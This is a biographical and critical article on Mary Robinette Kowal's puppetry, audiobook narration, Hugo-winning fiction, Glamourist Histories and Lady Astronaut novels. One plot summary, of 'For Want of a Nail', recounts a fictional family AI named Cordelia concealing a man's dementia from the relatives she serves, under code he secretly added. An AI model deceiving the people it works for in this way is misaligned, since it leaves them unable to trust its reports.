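# Mary Robinette Kowal: puppeteer, novelist and president of the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers of America

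## Puppetry, audiobook narration and first stories, to 2008

Mary Robinette Kowal (born 1969 in Raleigh, North Carolina) is an American puppeteer, audiobook narrator and writer of science fiction and fantasy. Her novel *The Calculating Stars* (2018), about women who become astronauts after an asteroid hits the Earth in 1952, won one of her four Hugo Awards. From 2019 to 2021 she was president of the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers of America (SFWA), a professional body that defends writers in disputes. It is now called the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers Association.

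In 2008, after nearly twenty years of working with puppets, Kowal won the Campbell Award for Best New Writer, which was renamed the Astounding Award in 2019. It is for writers in their first two years of professional publication. Members of the World Science Fiction Convention (Worldcon), which volunteers hold in a different city each year, vote on this prize and on the Hugo Awards. Anyone may buy a membership, so the voters are readers. SFWA's members, who are writers, vote each year on the Nebula Awards.

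### From East Carolina to *LazyTown*

Kowal took up puppetry in high school, in a troupe at a friend's church, but assumed nobody could make a living at it. At East Carolina University she majored in art education and minored in theater and speech. There she performed Audrey II, the man-eating plant in the musical *Little Shop of Horrors*, and a professional puppeteer came to see the show. In an interview for GeekDad's *Geeks of Note* (2010), she said she changed careers almost immediately.

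Accounts differ on when Kowal's career began. *Mary Robinette Kowal*, an interview in the science fiction trade magazine Locus, dates it from 1991, when she left for an internship at the Center for Puppetry Arts in Atlanta and did not go back. But in August 2009 Kowal called that year her twentieth as a professional, which means she started in 1989 or 1990, and GeekDad also gives 1989. The dates are consistent if she counts work she did as a student.

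Kowal's mentor in Atlanta had her walk a tabletop puppet, which looks like a marionette without strings, around a table for about 45 minutes while he talked to her. Once she could keep up the conversation and walk the puppet smoothly without watching it, he made her start over with the other hand. Kowal told Strange Horizons that she still practices this way as a writer. She picks one technique, such as dialogue, and keeps everything else in the piece easy until the new skill no longer needs her attention.

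Most of her puppetry has been on stage, and she founded her own company, Other Hand Productions. Her designs have won two Citations of Excellence from UNIMA-USA, the American branch of the international puppetry union. This is the highest award an American puppeteer can receive, according to a biography of her printed by Boskone, a Boston science fiction convention.

Kowal worked as a background puppeteer on the Jim Henson film *Elmo in Grouchland*. Two shots required Elmo to be a marionette. Kevin Clash, who performed Elmo, did not work marionettes, so Kowal operated the puppet for about two seconds of film.

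She then spent a year and a half in Iceland on the children's series *LazyTown*, where performers had to hold puppets weighing five to ten pounds above their heads. As an assistant puppeteer she did the "live hands", using her own hands as the character's while a colleague worked the rest of the body. In a diary on her website, Kowal described spending a morning in a hole in the stage so that the Mayor could stand behind a podium. On another day she had to throw a fried egg off a spatula, and she was still pleased that evening about a compliment she received for the scene. She also learned Icelandic and later translated a novel from it.

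### Four principles

Kowal explained what puppetry had taught her about fiction as a guest on the writing podcast *Writing Excuses*, at the 2009 Worldcon in Montreal. She recalled in *The principles of puppetry as related to fiction* that the novelist Brandon Sanderson, one of the hosts, let her choose the subject. In the episode, *The Four Principles of Puppetry, with Mary Robinette Kowal*, she promised five principles but gave only four, and the cartoonist Howard Tayler, another host, turned the missing one into a writing exercise.

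Focus, the first of them, indicates thought. An audience assumes a puppet is thinking about whatever it is looking at, and people also tend to look where someone else is looking. Turning the puppet's head therefore shows what it is thinking about and draws the audience's eyes to the same thing. Prose is even more limited, because it can show only one thing at a time. The reader thinks about whatever the sentence shows, which should also be what the character is thinking about.

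Breath indicates emotion. Someone who comes into a room panting has been running, while a long sigh suggests a different mood. Kowal applies the same idea to the speed of any action. In prose, the equivalent is sentence and paragraph length. Writers are often told that action scenes need short sentences, and she guesses this is because such sentences sound like someone talking between rapid breaths.

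Kowal uses "muscle" to mean the illusion that the puppet moves itself, even with the puppeteer in plain view. A puppet that jumps has to bend its knees first, then look up as it rises and down as it lands, as if thinking about the landing. A puppet that falls looks back at the place it fell from. In fiction, the illusion fails when a character acts because the plot requires it. Kowal also applies the idea to settings. Her example is a tannery placed in the middle of a city for the author's convenience, even though the neighbors would never have tolerated the waste in their streams.

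Puppeteers need meaningful movement because most puppets have no facial expressions and body language has to convey everything. Bad puppeteers bob the head on every word, which conveys nothing to the audience. Kowal illustrates the same fault in prose with a woman who says she dislikes what she is hearing and then looks away. The writer has used the gesture to fill a pause, and the reader cannot tell what the woman is looking at. Kowal replaces it with "She fiddled with the knife on the table."

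A puppeteer could stage that line and use all four principles in a few seconds. The puppet faces her partner. Her head turns down to the knife and stays there, and the audience looks at the knife too (focus). Only then does the hand move, since a hand that went first would seem to have somebody pushing it (muscle). It turns the knife over in small, quick motions, so she is agitated (breath). And because the thing in her hand is a knife, the pause has some menace in it, where a napkin would have given only nerves (meaningful movement). The prose can keep the same order. A writer who wanted more alarm could break it up: *She looked at the knife. Touched it. Turned it over.*

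Some of this is familiar workshop advice restated in puppetry terms. When the novelist Dan Wells, the third host, heard about muscle, he took it to mean solid motivation, and Kowal agreed. The puppetry terms are mostly of practical help, because it is easier to ask of a draft "would this gesture read from the back row?" than whether a character feels real. Kowal found muscle the hardest principle to explain. In Writing Excuses' *Puppetry as a Writing Metaphor* (2025), she said that she had lacked a good way to talk about it in 2009 and now calls it internal motivation.

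In the same episode she compared drafting a story to building a puppet. She first asks about the size of the theater, the audience and the budget. For a writer the budget is the word count, and a story of 3,000 words doesn't have room for many sets because each one uses up words. Then she works in layers, from a thumbnail drawing to an armature, clay, a mold, papier-mâché and paint. A sculptor who skips straight to the clay may end up with a head that collapses or has nowhere to put a hand. Her outlines serve as the armature, and they don't make her feel locked in because she expects to discover something at every layer.

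### Narration

Kowal began training as a reader in college, where she competed in interpretive reading, a branch of the debate team, and took radio classes that covered character voices. She took up radio theater after puppetry. Then she noticed that audiobooks were "like puppetry, but without the pain", as she put it in Writing Excuses' *Audiobook Narration, with Bruce D Richardson*, and switched as fast as she could. She meant physical pain, as building puppets has given her two third-degree burns. She started with podcasts that publish short stories in audio, which she recommends to beginners for practice, though they pay less than union rates. She has since recorded work by John Scalzi, Cory Doctorow, Kage Baker, Neal Stephenson and Seanan McGuire, along with her own novels.

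In *Reading Aloud* (2009), an essay for SFWA's website, Kowal lists five tools for separating characters: pitch, placement, pacing, accent and attitude. Pitch is the obvious one but the least reliable, since everyone uses more than one note when speaking.

Placement means where in the head or chest the voice resonates. To find it, a reader hums from low to high with one hand on the chest and the other on the nose, and feels the buzz move. Sound is brighter when it resonates in the nose and darker when it comes from the back of the throat, with the soft palate up as in a yawn. Saying the consonants G, K, D, T, B and P in order moves the voice from the back of the mouth to the front.

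Pacing covers rhythm as well as speed. Attitude is how the character feels about what is being said, and Kowal practices it by asking "What did you say?" as someone angry, as someone curious, and as a parent whose child has just talked back. She thinks attitude and pace are enough for most characters. She treats accent as a last resort, because a bad one ruins the story's credibility.

Voicing a child combines these tools. In *Reading Aloud 2*, Kowal recommends raising the pitch only a little, because the falsetto most people use shifts the placement so far that it sounds ridiculous. She also recommends removing the resonance that an adult body adds by speaking in the head voice, with the soft palate low and the sound kept out of the nose. A little extra breath and softer consonants make the voice sound younger. If the scene has two children, one of them can be breathier or more nasal. The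 reader should drop any voice that gets in the way of the emotion.

Other writers have found the scheme useful. One says in Swan Tower's *Public Readings from A to Z* (2021) that she could already do some character voices but did not know what she was adjusting until Kowal gave her names for it.

Kowal also counts the narrator as a character, whose voice listeners must recognize each time a line of dialogue ends. She suggests that authors start with the voice they use on the telephone. The reader can then stay neutral or become emotionally invested. She illustrates the difference with a Ray Bradbury passage in which a murderer looks at his fingers, then at the room, then at the body. The reader marks the most important phrase in each sentence and decides what the man feels at each look, perhaps wonder, then disorientation, then horror. Her limit is one vocal effect per sentence. She told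 Locus that neutral readings are less work but that she finds them dull to listen to.

Narration has also made her particular about prose. She says bad writing makes a narrator physically stumble. Punctuation matters more than many authors think, because it shows where a speaker would pause, and a narrator who finds a sentence ambiguous has little besides punctuation and context to go on.

Authors also tend to describe how characters look but forget to say how they sound, so the narrator has to invent a voice. In *Narrating, character voices, and filling the void*, Kowal describes giving Sylvester Torquill, a character in McGuire's books, a light Irish accent. Nothing in the text ruled it out, and the director liked it. McGuire says Sylvester has no such accent. In *Chimes at Midnight*, the next book Kowal recorded, McGuire specified how two new characters sound, describing one as "pure Toronto".

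When Kowal narrates her own novels, she can rewrite sentences that turn out to be awkward to read aloud. Studios normally record from the final proof, when the text can no longer change, but she arranged to record from the first typeset pages so that her changes also appear in the printed book, as she explained in Lightspeed's *Mary Robinette Kowal*.

### First stories

Kowal was writing fiction before she was a professional puppeteer. She began a novel at 16, finished it at 26 and then wrote nothing for about ten years. She started again when her brother moved his family to China and she made up a children's fantasy to stay in touch with her niece and nephew. Puppetry had taught her to build a character and hold an audience, but the script had always supplied the structure. By her own account, her early stories had good beginnings, middles and endings that didn't fit together. She outlined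 heavily to fix this, and in 2005 she attended the novelist Orson Scott Card's Literary Boot Camp.

Sources differ by a year on when Kowal was first published. According to Locus, her work appeared in literary journals from 2004. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Kowal, Mary Robinette* lists "Just Right", in the magazine *The First Line*, under 2005. The better date for her first sale is 2005, since Boskone gives that year and Kowal, speaking in 2025, placed the sale twenty years earlier.

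Her first professional publication was "Portrait of Ari", which Strange Horizons ran in 2006, though she thinks she had already sold a story to an anthology. She cut the story, about 2,500 words long, from the abandoned novel. Late at night in an art studio, a student named Tom slices himself with a craft knife. His girlfriend Ari heals him, and afterward he cannot remember it. In the novel Ari was an alien who could turn into a winged cougar. Kowal never explains in the story what Ari is, an accidental omission that she now believes made it work. She thinks readers supply about half of a story, much as a puppet is alive only because the audience agrees to believe in it. She also thinks the knife helped, because as an art major she had cut herself with one often enough to be frightened of it.

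Around this time she became art director of *Shimmer*, a small magazine she put together with Beth Wodzinski and a few others. *Shimmer* came out both in print and online. Established writers were telling newcomers that nobody took online fiction seriously, but Kowal says the founders dared to publish online because Strange Horizons had already shown that it could work.

"Portrait of Ari" made Kowal eligible for the Campbell Award for two years, and she won it in 2008, the second year. Her first novel was still two years away, so voters had only her short fiction to judge, including "For Solo Cello, op. 12" (2007), which had reached the preliminary Nebula ballot.

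## Short fiction, the Glamourist Histories and Writing Excuses, 2008 to 2017

In 2009, a year after winning the Campbell Award, Kowal reached the Hugo ballot with "Evil Robot Monkey", a 970-word story. George Mann had published it in the second volume of *The Solaris Book of New Science Fiction* (2008). Kowal started with a joke title, "Hairy Potter and the Evil Robot Monkey", and wanted to write a real story for it. Her editor asked for a different title.

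### A chimpanzee and two machines

Sly is a chimpanzee rather than a robot or a monkey. A brain implant has made him too clever for other chimps, but humans still see him as an animal. He loves making pots. When a group of schoolchildren turns up without warning and startles him, he throws his clay at the viewing window, and the children mock him. Sly then writes "SSA" on the window so that they will read "ASS" from the other side.

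Their teacher complains, and Sly's handler, Vern, has to confiscate the bucket of clay. Vern cannot say when Sly will get it back and tells him to clean the window. Sly is furious until he realizes that Vern is quietly leaving him some clay to work with.

Reviewers disagreed over whether this was enough for a story. The critic Abigail Nussbaum praised the writing but thought Kowal had only established Sly's plight, and in "trite and familiar" ways. Ian Sales and Matt Hilliard were dismissive. Charlie Jane Anders, in io9's *The Evil Robot Monkey Just Wants To Create*, called the story "awesomely depressing" and read it as being about an artist whom people treat as a curiosity.

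Nussbaum is right that very little changes. Sly ends up in the same pen with less clay, having gained only the knowledge that one person understands him. A story this short may not have had room for much more. The best-of-the-year anthology editors Gardner Dozois and Rich Horton both reprinted it. Kowal also gave it away on her website as an illustrated PDF and a six-minute recording, which she had made to test a new microphone.

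Kowal's first Hugo winner, "For Want of a Nail", began as a short story she had to write on site at a workshop in 2008. Dean Wesley Smith, one of the hosts, found it dull, but the guest instructor, *Asimov's Science Fiction* editor Sheila Williams, praised the opening scene. Several months later Williams asked whether Kowal had done anything else with it.

The two verdicts are compatible, given the trouble Kowal had with structure in those years. A reader could easily admire the first scene and be bored by the rest. Williams's question prompted her to turn the old piece into an entirely new story, which she sold to *Asimov's* in 2010. Earlier, when *Strange Horizons* bought "Portrait of Ari", the editor's notes had been mostly questions. Kowal told the magazine that the best editors work this way because it leaves the writer room to find the answer.

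The new story takes place on a generation ship, whose passengers live and die on the voyage. Space is limited, so people need permission to have children, and those who are no longer useful are "recycled", meaning killed. Rava is the "wrangler" of Cordelia, an artificial intelligence that has kept her family's records for years and handles most of their everyday tasks.

In *For Want of a Nail*, according to Writing Atlas' plot summary, Rava breaks Cordelia's chassis while trying to get her to dance. Cordelia can no longer connect to the ship, where her long-term memories are stored, and has only about a week's worth of working memory. Rava and her brother Ludoviko ask for help from their uncle Georgo, who was the wrangler before Rava. He doesn't recognize them because he has dementia, which Cordelia has been illegally hiding.

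Rava restores the connection with a cord from the ship's consignment shop. The title comes from the proverb in which a kingdom is lost for want of a horseshoe nail, and in this story two lives are lost for want of a cord. Cordelia's restored memories show that Georgo secretly added code that forced her to cover for him as he grew worse. She was supposed to serve the whole family, but she had been deceiving the rest of them for his sake.

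The family council decides to recycle Georgo. Its choice about Cordelia is harder. It could restore a copy of her from before Georgo's change and lose two years of family records, or switch to a backup machine and lose a close friend. It chooses the backup, and Rava shuts Cordelia down for good, with Cordelia's consent. Her name may allude to *King Lear*, where Cordelia is the daughter who won't lie to an old man who is about to lose his mind.

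A reviewer at Dreaming About Other Worlds, in the review *Asimov's Science Fiction* (2010), saw the story as being about Georgo abusing his power out of self-interest, but found that self-interest perfectly understandable. The reviewer also noted how helpless the family is once the machine it depends on breaks. Caroline E. Willis, in her Tangent Online review *Asimov's — September 2010*, admitted that the story disturbed her. She called it "meticulously, scrupulously horrifying" and a true tragedy, because all the characters are true to themselves and are still forced into awful situations.

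The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, however, says that the AI and her human co-worker "winningly tackle a mutual problem". That fairly describes the hunt for the cord but leaves out both deaths. According to Asimov's Science Fiction's *Science Fiction Awards*, the story won the 2011 Hugo for best short story, and Williams won that year's Hugo for best short-form editor.

"Kiss Me Twice" is a police procedural published in *Asimov's* in June 2011. Kowal began it for National Novel Writing Month, an event in which participants try to draft a novel in November. Its AI, Metta, belongs to a police department and works on cases with its detectives. While Detective Scott Huang is investigating a murder, attackers raid the station and steal the computer that holds her. Huang suspects that the raid and the murder are connected.

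Cordelia's trouble is caused by a man in the family who has authorized access to her code. Metta is kidnapped by outsiders, who can carry her out of the building because her mind runs on a particular computer. Huang therefore has to find his colleague as well as solve a murder.

The novelist Jim C. Hines liked Huang for treating Metta "more like a partner than a machine". The story reminded him of Isaac Asimov's novels about Elijah Baley, a detective who has to work with a robot. Ken Liu, another writer, praised "dialogue that sparkles with wit". "Kiss Me Twice" was a finalist for the Hugo, Nebula and Locus awards, but lost both the Hugo and the Nebula for best novella to Kij Johnson's "The Man Who Bridged the Mist". Asimov's Science Fiction (2012) reported that it also came second to Johnson's story in the magazine's readers' poll. Kowal posted the novella on her website in February 2012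 as a present to readers on her 43rd birthday.

### Writing Excuses

By then Kowal was also teaching every week on Writing Excuses, a podcast that Brandon Sanderson, Dan Wells and Howard Tayler had started in February 2008. Its slogan is "fifteen minutes long, because you're in a hurry, and we're not that smart", although episodes often last about twenty minutes. The hosts discuss a single topic and recommend a book of the week. They record many of the guest episodes at conventions.

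Kowal joined the permanent cast of Writing Excuses on June 5, 2011, in the first episode of season six, which was about whether creativity can be taught. She had already appeared several times as a guest, including in the 2009 episode on puppetry. Locus says that she has been part of the podcast since 2008, but that is the year the podcast began.

The four principles Kowal taught in 2009 can be applied to the opening of her story *Evil Robot Monkey*, published in 2008. The first four sentences, each 14 to 17 words long, describe only Sly's hands and feet, the wheel and the wet clay, and he isn't thinking about anything else (focus). The next sentence, in which someone bangs on the window, has eight words, and the three after it have at most 13 each (breath).

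The bang comes first, then Sly jumps and screams as the vase collapses, and then he throws it, so the reader has already seen the cause of each movement (muscle). He hurls the clay "like feces". An angry human potter might have thrown it too, but the comparison shows Sly behaving as zoo visitors would expect, moments after the clay had made his hands look almost human (meaningful movement).

Writing Excuses had won two Parsec Awards, which are for podcasts, before Kowal joined, and its fourth season was a Hugo finalist in 2011. Season six, her first, was a finalist in 2012. Season seven won the 2013 Hugo for best related work, which she shared with her co-hosts and which was her second Hugo. She won her third in 2014 for the novelette "The Lady Astronaut of Mars".

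In 2014 the four hosts also published *Shadows Beneath*, an anthology of stories they had brainstormed on the podcast and later critiqued there as first drafts. The book prints the transcripts and drafts along with the finished stories, including Kowal's "A Fire in the Heavens". A reviewer at MySF Reviews found the transcripts and drafts more interesting than anything else in the collection.

Audible, the audiobook company, sponsored Writing Excuses from October 2009 to July 2016, and listeners have funded it since. Starting with season twelve, in 2017, guest hosts including Wesley Chu and Mary Anne Mohanraj joined the regular cast.

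### From stories to novels

Kowal's first published novel, *Shades of Milk and Honey*, came out in 2010, and she had trouble with the longer form at first. She told Strange Horizons that the endings of her novels felt rushed, and it took her a while to work out that this was because she was still writing short-story endings, stopping as soon as she had resolved the story.

Kowal's explanation is about proportion. Suppose the first chapter of a 100,000-word novel is 4,000 words, or 4 percent of the book. In a 10,000-word story, the same share is 400 words. Novelists who try short fiction often write the 4,000 words anyway, and the result reads like the first chapter of a longer work. Kowal was making the opposite mistake, writing endings for novels at short-story length. A 400-word ending may be ample for the story, but it would be only 0.4 percent of the novel.

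The percentages are only a guide, and very short stories depart from them. In "Evil Robot Monkey" the bang on the window comes after 61 words, about 6 percent of the way in. Placing it at 4 percent would have left fewer than 40 words to show Sly enjoying his clay.

### The Glamourist Histories

*Shades of Milk and Honey* is the first of five novels set in the Regency, the period of British history when Jane Austen published her books. Kowal describes the series as Jane Austen with magic. The magic, called glamour, creates illusions, and she compares it to painting with light. She told Lightspeed that it is "largely useless", which is why well-bred young women learn it, much as they learned music and watercolors in Austen's day. Working glamour tires the body like hard exercise, and people who attempt too much can faint.

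Kowal worked out a scientific basis for the magic in the Glamourist Histories. Glamourists manipulate the electromagnetic spectrum. Coldmongers move heat, which lets them chill things but rarely freeze them, and they mostly find work with people such as greengrocers. Her characters have no words for most of this physics, so she has to describe it without modern terms. She admits that the science doesn't withstand close examination.

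To keep the language in period, Kowal ran Austen's complete works through a concordance program, which lists every word a text contains, and turned the list into a spellcheck dictionary. The software flags any word she types that Austen never used. She then looks the word up, and may use it if it existed at the time with the same meaning. She allows herself some leeway because people usually say a word for some time before it appears in print.

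The dictionary cannot flag period words that sound modern. Austen used "electricity", but Kowal feels she can't, because readers would take it for an anachronism. She had the same problem with a wheelchair she found while researching the fifth book, a design with a small steam engine that she dated to 1811. She left it out because readers would have assumed that she had invented it and that the book was steampunk, a genre built around imaginary steam-powered machines.

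Kowal thinks the hardest thing to write in *Valour and Vanity* (2014) was probably its imitation of Lord Byron. She had built a scene around a poem that he had supposedly not yet published, then discovered that she had the publication date wrong. None of his other poems fit, so she rewrote part of "The Prophecy of Dante" to be about glamourists instead of poets. The original is in terza rima, three-line stanzas in which the middle line of each sets the rhyme for the next, so changing one line meant changing others.

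Kowal is good at this kind of mimicry. When the fantasy novelist Patrick Rothfuss joined Twitter, he and five friends, including Kowal, posted as him, and the public voted on which one was real. Kowal adapted sentences from his blog and checked which expressions he used. She got 42 percent of the vote, and Rothfuss came second with 15 percent.

Kowal did not want to write Regency romances forever, and she used the sequels to prepare her readers for something else. She told *Locus* that she changed genre with each book but made them all look like the same kind of novel. *Glamour in Glass* (2012) is a military spy novel, *Without a Summer* (2013) a courtroom thriller and *Valour and Vanity* a heist. She calls the last, *Of Noble Family* (2015), basically a soap opera.

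The disguise affects how the plots unfold. In *Glamour in Glass*, the heroine, Jane, is newly married, a little naive and unaware of the spying. The opening therefore feels like a drawing-room novel, and the adventure begins once she understands what is going on. Kowal concedes that the book is quieter than most fantasy readers expect.

Kowal modeled the coldmongers in *Without a Summer*, who are in conflict over their employment, on the Luddites, the English textile workers who destroyed machinery in the 1810s. She had thought the Luddites were afraid of technology, but her research persuaded her that they were protesting a social change. Weaving had been skilled work that whole families did at home. The machines moved it to factories where unskilled workers could do it, which also left parents with nobody to look after the children.

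*Valour and Vanity* is set in Venice partly because Kowal narrates her own audiobooks. She had set *Glamour in Glass* in Brussels, where the characters speak French, a language she doesn't speak. She then chose a country whose language she knew, but learned that Venetians of the period spoke Venetian, not Italian. In the book, they often speak too quickly for Jane to follow. When an interviewer asked whether she had lived with pirates to research the attack that opens the novel, Kowal mentioned her four years on the board of SFWA.

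*Of Noble Family*, which Kowal jokingly calls "Regency grimdark", is much darker. Jane and her husband, Vincent, travel to a slave plantation in Antigua. Some early readers complained that the couple's views on slavery were too modern. Kowal answers that Britain's abolition movement was very large at the time and that Austen could refer to slavery indirectly because her audience would understand. In *Emma*, for example, Mrs. Elton's father is a merchant from Bristol, a port known for the slave trade. Modern readers miss such hints, so Kowal added explanations that Austen would not have needed, such as a mention that Jane and Vincent had signed abolitionist petitions.

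*Ghost Talkers* (2016) moved her historical fiction forward a century, to the First World War. The heroine, Ginger Stuyvesant, deals with ghosts as her job. Kowal had already written short stories about Ginger, and the novel grew out of their backstory. She had to work to keep the darkness of the war from overwhelming the book. Her research showed her how much of what she knew came from American war films about men at the front. She told *Locus* that these films leave out the women who drove ambulances and carried orders to the front lines by motorcycle. Kowal says most people forget about the novel because her book tour started on Election Day 2016.

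## The Lady Astronaut stories and novels, 2012 to 2025

Like *Ghost Talkers*, which followed four years later, Kowal's 2012 story "The Lady Astronaut of Mars" is set in an alternate twentieth century. It came out in *Rip-Off!*, an anthology that Audible released only as an audiobook. Each story in it begins with the first line of a famous work. Kowal chose *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, so hers opens with a girl named Dorothy who lives on the Kansas prairie with her Uncle Henry and Aunt Em.

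In the text version of Kowal's *The Lady Astronaut of Mars* (2013), Dorothy has grown up to be a doctor on Mars. One of her patients is the narrator, Elma York, who is 63 and became famous on the first expedition there, thirty years earlier. Elma used to make paper eagles out of old punch cards while she waited for her husband's programs to run. She gave one to Dorothy, who still has it, but Elma doesn't remember her at first.

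The director of the Mars space center then offers Elma one more flight. She would spend three years alone in a small ship to set up equipment near a habitable planet orbiting another star. The radiation is likely to cause cancer within fifteen years, so the director wants an old pilot. Elma longs to go, but her husband, Nathaniel, has about a year to live and perhaps three months before he is completely paralyzed. Nathaniel tells her to take the job.

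### Was it a novelette?

At a party after the 2013 Hugo ceremony, Kowal checked the newly released figures to see whether her story had come close to being a finalist. It had received the third-most nominations for best novelette, enough to be a finalist, but the administrators had ruled it ineligible because it was an audiobook. They considered it instead for best dramatic presentation (short form), an award that mostly goes to television episodes, and it had too few nominations in that category.

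The official list of finalists, The Hugo Awards' *2013 Hugo Awards*, does not include Kowal's story among its five novelettes, although The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes it as shortlisted that year. Dreaming About Other Worlds' *2013 Hugo Award Longlist* (2016), a longer list of nominees, includes the story and marks it ineligible.

Kowal wrote to the administrators and published the emails on her website, in *Perhaps you noticed that my novelette Lady Astronaut of Mars had enough nominations to make the Hugo ballot* (2013). Todd Dashoff, who ran the awards that year, explained that Kowal had mentioned stage directions in the original. He and his colleagues believed that the text she posted in February 2013 left those directions out, so they treated the recording as a different work, closer to drama.

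Kowal answered that the text on her website was exactly what she had given the narrator. Only two of its five passages in square brackets were stage directions, "Dorothy as child" and "snorts". The other three were lines the narrator could cut. She also asked the administrators to contact authors in future, so that nobody else would learn such news at a party.

Dashoff consulted his colleagues again, and they kept to their decision. Their position was weak by then, because the difference he had cited did not exist. If the text counted as a novelette on Kowal's website, it is hard to see why it had not counted as one when somebody read it aloud.

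The administrators had a better argument on precedent. In 2009 the Hugos had accepted *METAtropolis*, an audio anthology edited by John Scalzi, as a dramatic presentation. Kowal understood that its individual stories had also been eligible as fiction. Cheryl Morgan, a member of the Hugos' marketing committee, had heard the same, but a commenter on Morgan's *The Audio Book Mess* reported that the 2009 administrator denied saying so. None of the stories came close to making the ballot, so nobody had needed to decide whether they were eligible.

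Morgan was replying to a widely shared post that accused the administrators of fraud and misogyny. She thought they had followed precedent in a gray area, but called it rude that nobody explained the decision to Kowal in person on the night. She opposed telling authors before the vote because an angry author could start a campaign and taint the whole ballot. That worry is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why Kowal had to write and ask afterward.

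It was unclear whether the story would get a second chance. One Hugo rule excludes any work that received enough nominations for the ballot in an earlier year. Dashoff thought the website text should qualify for 2014, but the next administrator would decide. On September 11, 2013, ten days after the ceremony, Tor.com, an online magazine owned by Kowal's publisher, ran the story in a version she preferred. Its editor, Patrick Nielsen Hayden, wrote that the story deserved a large readership as well as a place on the ballot.

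The 2014 Hugo administrators accepted the story. Locus' *2014 Hugo and Campbell Awards Finalists* (2014) lists both the audiobook and the website as places of publication. The story won the Hugo for best novelette, beating finalists that included Ted Chiang's "The Truth of Fact, the Truth of Feeling".

Kowal also set out to change the rule. Dashoff had suggested an amendment, and several readers who regularly attended the business meetings offered to help. The members of Worldcon make up the World Science Fiction Society (WSFS), and they can amend the Hugo rules by passing a change at one convention and ratifying it at the next. An amendment called "A Story by Any Other Name" passed in London in 2014 (WSFS, 2016). It opened the fiction categories to any work in which "the text is the primary form of communication", with print, audiobooks and ebooks as examples.

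The amendment succeeded in August 2015 after "a lot of wrangling about language", according to the fan news site File 770's report from the meeting. The Nebulas had settled the same question several years before Kowal's dispute. In *The 2023 Hugo Awards*, a post about a later eligibility scandal, Kowal recalled that she had disliked the answer she got in 2013 but had at least received one.

Martin Petto, in the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, called the winning story "shaky" and attributed its success to sympathy over the disqualification and to "the twin voter vices of nostalgia and sentimentality". Sympathy may have helped in 2014, but it cannot explain the 2013 nominations, which came before the disqualification.

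Petto has a point about nostalgia, given the punch-card eagle and the girl from Oz, but the charge of sentimentality is less fair. According to the Encyclopedia, the story avoids it, and Elma is frank about her worse feelings. She hates being healthy while Nathaniel is not. When the director asks whether the doctors have given Nathaniel a date, she makes him say "death" just to hurt him a little.

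### A meteorite in 1952

Kowal went back to Elma when she wanted to move from fantasy novels to science fiction. She told *Locus* that some of her readers came to her for history, so she looked for a science fiction idea that still included history. *The Calculating Stars* (2018) is about how Elma became an astronaut.

On March 3, 1952, a meteorite hits the East Coast of the United States, destroying Washington and killing most of the government, including President Thomas Dewey. In the real world Dewey lost the 1948 election to Harry Truman, so Kowal's history departs from ours before the impact. The highest surviving official in the line of succession is the secretary of agriculture, Charles Brannan, who held the same post under Truman in real life.

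Elma is a mathematician who flew military aircraft in the Second World War as one of the Women Airforce Service Pilots. She and Nathaniel, a rocket engineer, survive, but many of her relatives die in the impact and the tsunamis that follow. She calculates that the strike's effects on the climate will be even worse.

At first, dust in the air blocks sunlight and causes a miniature ice age. But the meteorite has also thrown an enormous amount of water into the atmosphere. Water vapor traps heat, so the planet begins to warm as the dust settles. A warmer ocean gives off more vapor, which traps still more heat. Elma calculates that the Earth will be uninhabitable within decades and that the oceans will eventually boil.

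The couple take her figures to Brannan. If she is right, no shelter on Earth will be enough, and people have only a few decades to learn to live somewhere else. The United States and the United Nations agree to start a space program to found colonies. The UN sets up the International Aerospace Coalition, with Nathaniel as lead engineer, and Elma joins it as a computer, which in the 1950s could still mean a person who did calculations.

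The coalition's first astronauts are all men. Elma and her colleagues object, pointing out that women already calculate the rockets' trajectories, that many of them are experienced pilots, and that a colony can't last beyond one generation without women. The director, Norman Clemons, and the leading astronaut, Stetson Parker, still think women do not belong in space.

Elma organizes an air show for female pilots and appears on a children's television science program, where she becomes known as the Lady Astronaut. The campaign depends on her fame, which she finds almost unbearable. She has an anxiety disorder, and speaking in public can make her physically sick. After a rocket crash endangers the space program's funding, she has to testify before Congress, and she finally sees a doctor to help her get through it.

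Elma's treatment is Miltown, a tranquilizer popular in the 1950s. It works, but she lies about taking it to pass the astronauts' medical examination. Parker has been hiding a leg injury that would ground him, and when he finds out about the Miltown, he threatens to expose her unless she keeps his secret. He eventually needs surgery, and Elma gets his place on a mission to the Moon.

When the coalition in Kowal's series finally accepts applications from women, it rejects almost all the candidates of color. Elma, who is Jewish and white, recognizes sexism immediately but has to learn to notice rules that admit her but exclude her Black colleagues. The reviewer James Nicoll praised Kowal for including the period's real attitudes to race and gender. Kowal told Locus that her research had contradicted the common belief that only white men had worked on space travel.

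The novel won the 2018 Nebula Award for best novel and the 2018 Sidewise Award for long-form alternate history. In 2019 it won the Hugo for best novel, which was Kowal's fourth Hugo and her first for a novel. That year it also won the Locus Award for best science fiction novel, which readers of *Locus* magazine vote on. *Publishers Weekly* called the book "outstanding". Seibold reported in *Project Hail Mary Writer Andy Weir Has A Great Book Recommendation* (2026) that Weir, who also wrote *The Martian*, has been recommending it.

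### Fast rockets and slow computers

For events set after 1952, Kowal could no longer look up how NASA had done something. She made it a rule that rocketry and other space technology can be up to about twenty years ahead of its real date, because her characters are in a much greater hurry. In a book set in 1969, for example, they can use technology from the space shuttle, which first flew in 1981. Their batteries are also much better than real ones were at the time.

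Computers, by contrast, develop slightly more slowly in Kowal's timeline. She reasons that the real space program pushed engineers to make computers smaller, since a spacecraft had to carry one. Her coalition solves much of that problem by sending up women who can do the calculations themselves, so there is less pressure to improve the machines.

If a ship on its way to Mars has to correct its course, Elma takes the readings, works out the burn with pencil and paper, and checks it against tables. In more familiar science fiction, the crew would have a computer calculate the burn. The rule therefore gives Elma a reason to be on board, as well as keeping the period details consistent.

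Kowal had used the same reasoning in the novelette, where the mission needs a pilot because the programming is too complicated for an unmanned ship. Otherwise the story doesn't follow the rule, which she worked out later. Programmers still use punch cards, but engineers can launch a ship at nearly the speed of light and have found a way to bend space.

The dates do not fit perfectly either. Kowal told Locus that the novelette gave no date and that she later placed it around 1982. In the Tor.com version, however, Elma says she met Dorothy in 1952, while the first Mars expedition was in preparation. Thirty years after that expedition would be about 1982, but in the novels the meteorite strikes in 1952 and nobody goes to Mars until the 1960s.

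By the fourth novel, people have already landed on Mars and know more about it than we do, so Kowal lets them know everything scientists have learned about it since the time of the story. They still have to build with the tools of their own time, which rules out 3D printers. She admits she has no idea how her astronauts deal with radiation and doesn't mention it in the book.

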